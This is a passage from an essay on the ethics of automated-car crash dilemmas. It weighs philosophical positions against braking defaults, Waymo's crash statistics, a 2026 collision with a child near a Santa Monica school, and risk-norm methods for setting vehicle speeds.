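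One objection is that this is irrational, because each of us would be less likely to die if cars minimised deaths. Lawlor replies that this may not be true of careful people, who could die because others were reckless. If cars respect safe spaces, people have more control over their own safety and more reason to be careful. Lawlor offers this only as a possibility and relies mainly on the moral point that a patient who needs an organ can rationally oppose killing someone to get it. That is a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, but 180 times as many expected deaths is still hard to accept, especially when ordinary driving already exposes people on the pavement to some risk.

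### Volvo's version

Volvo Cars, where Nilsson worked, had already said publicly that its cars would combine caution with braking. In the 2016 interview with IBTimes UK, Trent Victor said that the car would slow down or change lanes to stay where it could resolve conflicts. If a conflict still occurred, he said, the car would have so little time that it would mainly brake. Chief executive Håkan Samuelsson gave a more definite rule at the 2017 Geneva motor show, as CarAdvice's *Volvo autonomous cars 'won't make moral decisions' for occupants* reports. He said the car always brakes for something in its way, steers aside only if the space there is empty, and otherwise keeps braking.

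Engineers at Google held a similar view. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) reports that Andrew Chatham said Google's cars had encountered nothing close to a trolley problem in millions of miles. Davnall quotes Chatham as saying that the answer to the problem is almost always to "slam on the brakes".

Samuelsson's rule supplies the instruction missing from Johansson and Nilsson's abstract. Samuelsson is right that the car itself would never make a moral decision, but, as Nyholm and Smids point out, people make the morally important one earlier, when they plan how the car will respond. Whoever chose Volvo's rule decided that a car facing the truck should not swerve into the pedestrian to save its passengers. Empty space is also hard to recognise in practice. Davnall would have the car brake even beside an empty verge,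 because a hidden bump or ditch could make it skid or roll over.

### Should the public decide?

In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), the philosopher Paulo and the lawyer Kirchmair argue for a more democratic answer, in which "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". They propose comparing public preferences with the recommendations of established moral theories and using human rights as a tie-breaker. On age, for example, surveys and moral theories are both divided, so Paulo and Kirchmair apply the right to equality and conclude that the car should ignore age. They regard the widespread preference for saving the larger group as perhaps their most important finding.

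Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a largely sympathetic review of the book, disputes the evidence for that finding. Paulo and Kirchmair report in the book that when a survey let participants choose to treat both groups equally, 81.6% still preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer checked the survey's supplementary data and found that the two figures appear to be swapped. If so, the preference for saving more lives may depend heavily on whether the question forces people to choose between the groups.

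Hölzer also complains that the book lacks an engineer's point of view. Current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, allows a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking, causes no collision with another road user, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving gives human life the highest priority and rules out weighing people by personal characteristics. Hölzer concludes that braking must be the default until cars can adequately estimate the consequences of swerving.

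Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the review as a doctoral candidate and does not speak for the company. The review's conclusion is more provisional than Lawlor's, since better technology could overturn it. Paulo and Kirchmair could also reply that a braking default affects who dies, so the public should have a say in that default too.

People who work on these cars also disagree. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 experts, most of whom had helped develop automated vehicles, about two cases with no good outcome. In one, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of a car, which must hit it and kill the occupant or swerve and kill someone on the pavement. Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives saved and ten to the rules of the road. In the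 boulder case, eight held firmly that the car should spare the pedestrian, because the occupant had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. Lawlor would also keep the car off the pavement, but not for that reason, since Lawlor counts the inside of the car as a safe space too.

Six gave evasive answers. One of them said that developers should stop if the technology could not make such toss-ups very rare, which is close to Johansson and Nilsson's position. A car that drove as they recommend would have slowed before the blind bend. The boulder case is harder for them, because a boulder may fall at any distance from the car.

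### A default that does not rank victims

Johansson and Nilsson's best reply is to adopt a default for the rare cases that remain. The car would brake as hard as possible in its lane and steer only into clear space. This would give Nyholm and Smids the definite response they ask for, and the car's behaviour would no longer be the accidental by-product that Gerdes warns about. The car would not need to count or identify the people in front of it, because it would respond the same way regardless, and in that sense it would not be choosing whom to kill.

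The people who set the default would still be making a moral choice, and they would know in advance that it favours the pedestrian over the passengers in the truck case. They would have to defend it with reasons like Lawlor's or Davnall's. But they would not have to rank possible victims, and the number of lives lost by not ranking them depends on how often dilemmas occur. If weighing lives would save one more person than braking in each dilemma, using the default would lose one life a year in a fleet that meets one dilemma a year, and a hundred in a fleet that meets a hundred. So if Johansson and Nilsson can make dilemmas rarer, a simple rule for them becomes easier to justify.

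## Where the two sides part: how rare, at what cost, and at whose risk

Suppose, for illustration, that an automated car meets one crash dilemma in every 100 million hours of driving. Someone who rides in it for an hour a day could expect to wait more than 270,000 years for one. But a fleet of about 2.7 million cars, each driven an hour a day, will cover a billion hours a year and meet about ten dilemmas. Johansson and Nilsson can point to the rider's long wait, while Nyholm and Smids can point to the fleet's ten dilemmas a year, because the manufacturer knows they are coming and has already programmed what its cars will do.

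### What robotaxi crashes reveal about dilemmas

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas.

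| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
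| Airbag deployed, head-on | 13 | 9 | could be chance |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the percentages and differences that the company gives.

An outside study had similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers picked out the crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

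These figures put a rough ceiling on dilemmas. By definition, a dilemma seriously harms someone, so it should normally appear among the three crashes in the top row. Assuming the cars averaged 15 mph, they drove for about 18 million hours and had one such crash per 6 million hours. At that rate, a fleet driving a billion hours a year would have about 170 crashes with serious injuries, compared with about 3,200 for human drivers. Anywhere from none to all of the 170 might be dilemmas.

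The record is still much too short to confirm a rate as low as one in 100 million hours. Even a fleet that never met a dilemma would have to drive for about 300 million hours to establish with 95% confidence that the true rate was below that. At 15 mph this is 4.5 billion miles, nearly 17 times as far as Waymo's cars have gone. The count also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, so it misses the induced incidents that worried Warg and colleagues, such as a truck that swerves into somebody else.

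The breakdown by crash type is more informative than the total. Slowing down should help least in head-on crashes, like the one with the truck in Nyholm and Smids's example, and Waymo's record is least impressive there too, though nine cases are too few to conclude much. The large reductions in other types of crash don't prove that caution was responsible, since computers also don't drive drunk or get distracted by phones. The comparison excludes freeways, so it is weak evidence about fast roads, where dilemmas could most easily arise.

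### A child near a school in Santa Monica

One Waymo crash closely resembles the case of the child and the parked vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) near an elementary school, past a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

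Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give an impact speed.

If the company's figure is right, a slightly slower car would have stopped in time. When two cars brake equally hard from the same point, the difference between the squares of their speeds stays the same. So at the place where a car that began braking at 15 mph comes to rest, a car that began at 17 mph is still doing

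√(17² − 15²) = 8 mph

The Waymo car was below 6 mph when it hit the girl, so it had already passed that place. A car doing 15 mph would also have covered less ground before it started to brake. If the girl had come into view at the same distance, the slower car would have stopped short of her, whatever the reaction time and braking force, as long as both were the same at the two speeds.

The speed limit where the crash happened was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The crash therefore supports Johansson and Nilsson's claim that a modest tactical decision can prevent a collision. It also shows that a car with an excellent overall record was driving a little too fast for an unexpected hazard. The crash was not a dilemma, because the girl was the only person in danger in the published accounts and braking was plainly the right response.

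Waymo's comparison with a human driver starts at 17 mph, so it measures how well the car reacted but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is looking into the speed. Its notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), opens an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, but contains no finding. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that, according to Santa Monica police, the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. That may matter to a court, but a quantitative risk norm counts the injury in full, whoever was at fault.

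### How slowly the car would have to go

Slowing down by two miles per hour makes little difference on one street. To work out how much caution would slow cars across a whole road network, engineers need a rule for choosing the speed, such as precautionary safety. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues explain this rule with an example about pedestrians in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022). Mattias Brännström, who co-wrote the paper on the risk norm, helped develop the method.

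The engineers begin with a risk norm, which in the example they derive from Swedish injury statistics and an estimate of the hours people drive. The norm allows at most one collision with a pedestrian at less than 10 km/h in 100,000 hours. The limit becomes ten times stricter with each further 10 km/h of impact speed, reaching one collision in a billion hours at more than 40 km/h.

They then need to know how often a pedestrian appears in the road (the exposure) and the car's capability, which they measure by simulating its emergency braking. If a pedestrian appears once every *E* hours, and a share *p* of these encounters ends in an impact at a given speed, such impacts happen once every *E*/*p* hours. The car may drive at the speed being considered only if *E*/*p* is at least as long as the norm requires.

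For an urban road with a speed of 70 km/h, the example assumes one pedestrian in 10,000 hours. A car doing 60 km/h has a 5% chance of hitting that pedestrian at an impact speed of 10 to 20 km/h. This gives one such collision in 10,000/0.05 = 200,000 hours, but the norm allows at most one in a million hours. So the car must drive slower than 60 km/h there.

Dividing the assumed exposure by the norm gives the largest share of encounters that may end in a collision on each kind of road:

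| Road | One pedestrian in | Impacts at 10–20 km/h | Impacts above 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, 30 km/h | 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 | car too slow |
| Urban, 50 km/h | 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Urban, 70 km/h | 10,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Highway, 100 km/h | 10 million hours | no limit | 1 in 100 |

Krook and colleagues do not say which lower speed would be acceptable on the 70 km/h road. At 50 km/h, a ten-kilometre trip would take 12 minutes instead of about eight and a half. That delay might be acceptable to passengers but not to drivers stuck behind the car.

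The manufacturer can also use better equipment to let the car drive faster. For the car to drive at 70 km/h, the manufacturer has to reduce the chance of an impact at 10–20 km/h to 1%. Krook and colleagues suggest doing this with a mathematical proof that the car never hits a pedestrian as long as its sensing, planning and braking each behave as specified. The engineers then divide the 1% among the three, and each share is the allowed probability that the part fails to meet its specification. The proof also assumes a maximum speed for pedestrians, and Krook and colleagues acknowledge that somebody would have to check this assumption on real roads.

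The exposure figures are also assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If pedestrians appear on the 70 km/h road once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 10,000, a car that just meets the 1% limit will have ten times as many collisions as the norm allows. This seems to me the weakest part of the method in practice, because people step into fast roads so rarely that a company would have to drive for a very long time to measure how often it happens.

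### When caution moves the danger

Slowing down can also endanger someone else. Khastgir and colleagues consider three cars driving in a line at 72 km/h. The middle car is 40 metres behind the first and 20 metres ahead of the third. Its radar may register spray from a wet road as a vehicle, causing the car to brake hard, at 0.8 g, for no reason. At 72 km/h a car covers 20 metres in one second, so if the third car can brake equally hard, its driver has one second to react.

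Khastgir and colleagues rate this hazard ASIL D, the strictest grade. If the middle car pulls away from the car behind, the severity and controllability ratings each improve by one step and the grade falls to B. But the gap in front shrinks by as much as the gap behind grows. Once the middle car has gained ten metres, both gaps are 30 metres, and if it keeps closing on the car ahead, a collision with that car becomes the new hazard. Khastgir and colleagues conclude that the two manoeuvres conflict and that the system has to find the best compromise.

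The system in their case is driver assistance. An automated driving system could leave a longer gap in front from the start, giving it more room to adjust when someone follows too closely. The robotaxi record is somewhat reassuring. Crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, but Waymo still has 48% fewer of them than human drivers would. In the IIHS study, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, driverless cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Although they come from different data, the two results together suggest that most of the remaining cases are human drivers hitting the robotaxi. Cautious driving may provoke some of these crashes, but not enough to offset the overall reduction.

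### Who bears the risk that is left

Most choices that shift risk from one person to another are much less dramatic than a dilemma. One example is how much space a car leaves when overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a billion such manoeuvres, leaving one metre seriously injures four cyclists and one car passenger, while leaving a metre and a half seriously injures one cyclist and three passengers. The wider gap reduces the total from five to four but triples the number of injured passengers. The engineer who sets the gap decides how many of each group will get hurt, even though the car never has to choose between two people about to die.

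Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan replied to engineers in 2019 that small choices about safety margins add up to a distribution of deaths. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, likewise argues for treating crash ethics as risk management, and Himmelreich holds that everyday choices, such as how to approach a crosswalk, matter more than dilemmas. These arguments are consistent with Johansson and Nilsson's emphasis on tactical decisions but in tension with their paper's title, because a car that makes dilemmas rare by adjusting its speed and position also changes who is exposed to the remaining danger.

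Precautionary safety does this on a large scale. In the table of permitted impacts, a car on a 50 km/h urban road may hit one pedestrian in a million at more than 40 km/h, while a car on a highway may hit one in a hundred. The permitted risk in each encounter is therefore 10,000 times higher for someone who has to walk along a highway after a breakdown than for someone crossing a street in town. This is reasonably defensible, because the norm allows no more such collisions per hour on the highway than in town, and slowing every car on the highway would add a great deal of travel time to protect very few people. The stranded driver could still fairly object that the rarity of pedestrians on highways is a poor reason to give them less protection.

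So far, robotaxis do not appear to have shifted danger onto pedestrians. Pedestrians are involved in about 4% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 9% of those expected from human drivers. These figures do not separate children from adults, so the risk could still be unevenly distributed between them.

Warg and colleagues recognise this problem in their own proposal. If children are harder for cars to avoid than adults, a manufacturer could meet its limit on deaths by allotting all of them to collisions with children. Warg and colleagues write that this would hardly be acceptable, even if the total were low compared with the number of people human drivers kill. Their formula allows this because it adds up the deaths in each class without regard to who died, so ten dead children would satisfy a limit just as well as two dead children and eight dead adults.

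The obvious remedy is a separate limit for children. But Warg and colleagues also want engineers to distinguish only between groups that the car's sensors can tell apart. They see no point in a category for pedestrians with haemophilia, for instance, since the car could not recognise them. Age is a difficult case because current systems cannot detect it reliably, as Hölzer points out.

A car can still protect children without recognising them, by slowing down where they are likely to be, and investigators can check the ages of the injured afterwards. The 15 mph zone beside the Santa Monica school slows cars for this reason, but it ended about 40 feet before where the car hit the girl. A car that set its own speed by the number of children likely to be nearby could have kept to 15 mph a little longer during the morning drop-off.
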